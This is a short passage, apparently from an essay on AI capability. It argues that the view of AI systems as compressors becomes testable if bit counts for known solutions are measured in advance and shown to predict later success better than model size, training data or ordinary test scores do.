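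The reply would be testable if its supporters fixed the tasks and tools in advance, counted the bits in the shared equipment, and used the result to predict something they had not already measured. The best test would use problems that have known solutions but are currently too hard for every system. Researchers could measure how many bits each system still needs to specify those solutions, then give all the systems more time and see which ones begin to succeed. If the bit counts predicted later success better than size, training data and ordinary test scores did, describing these systems as compressors would add information beyond their success rates.
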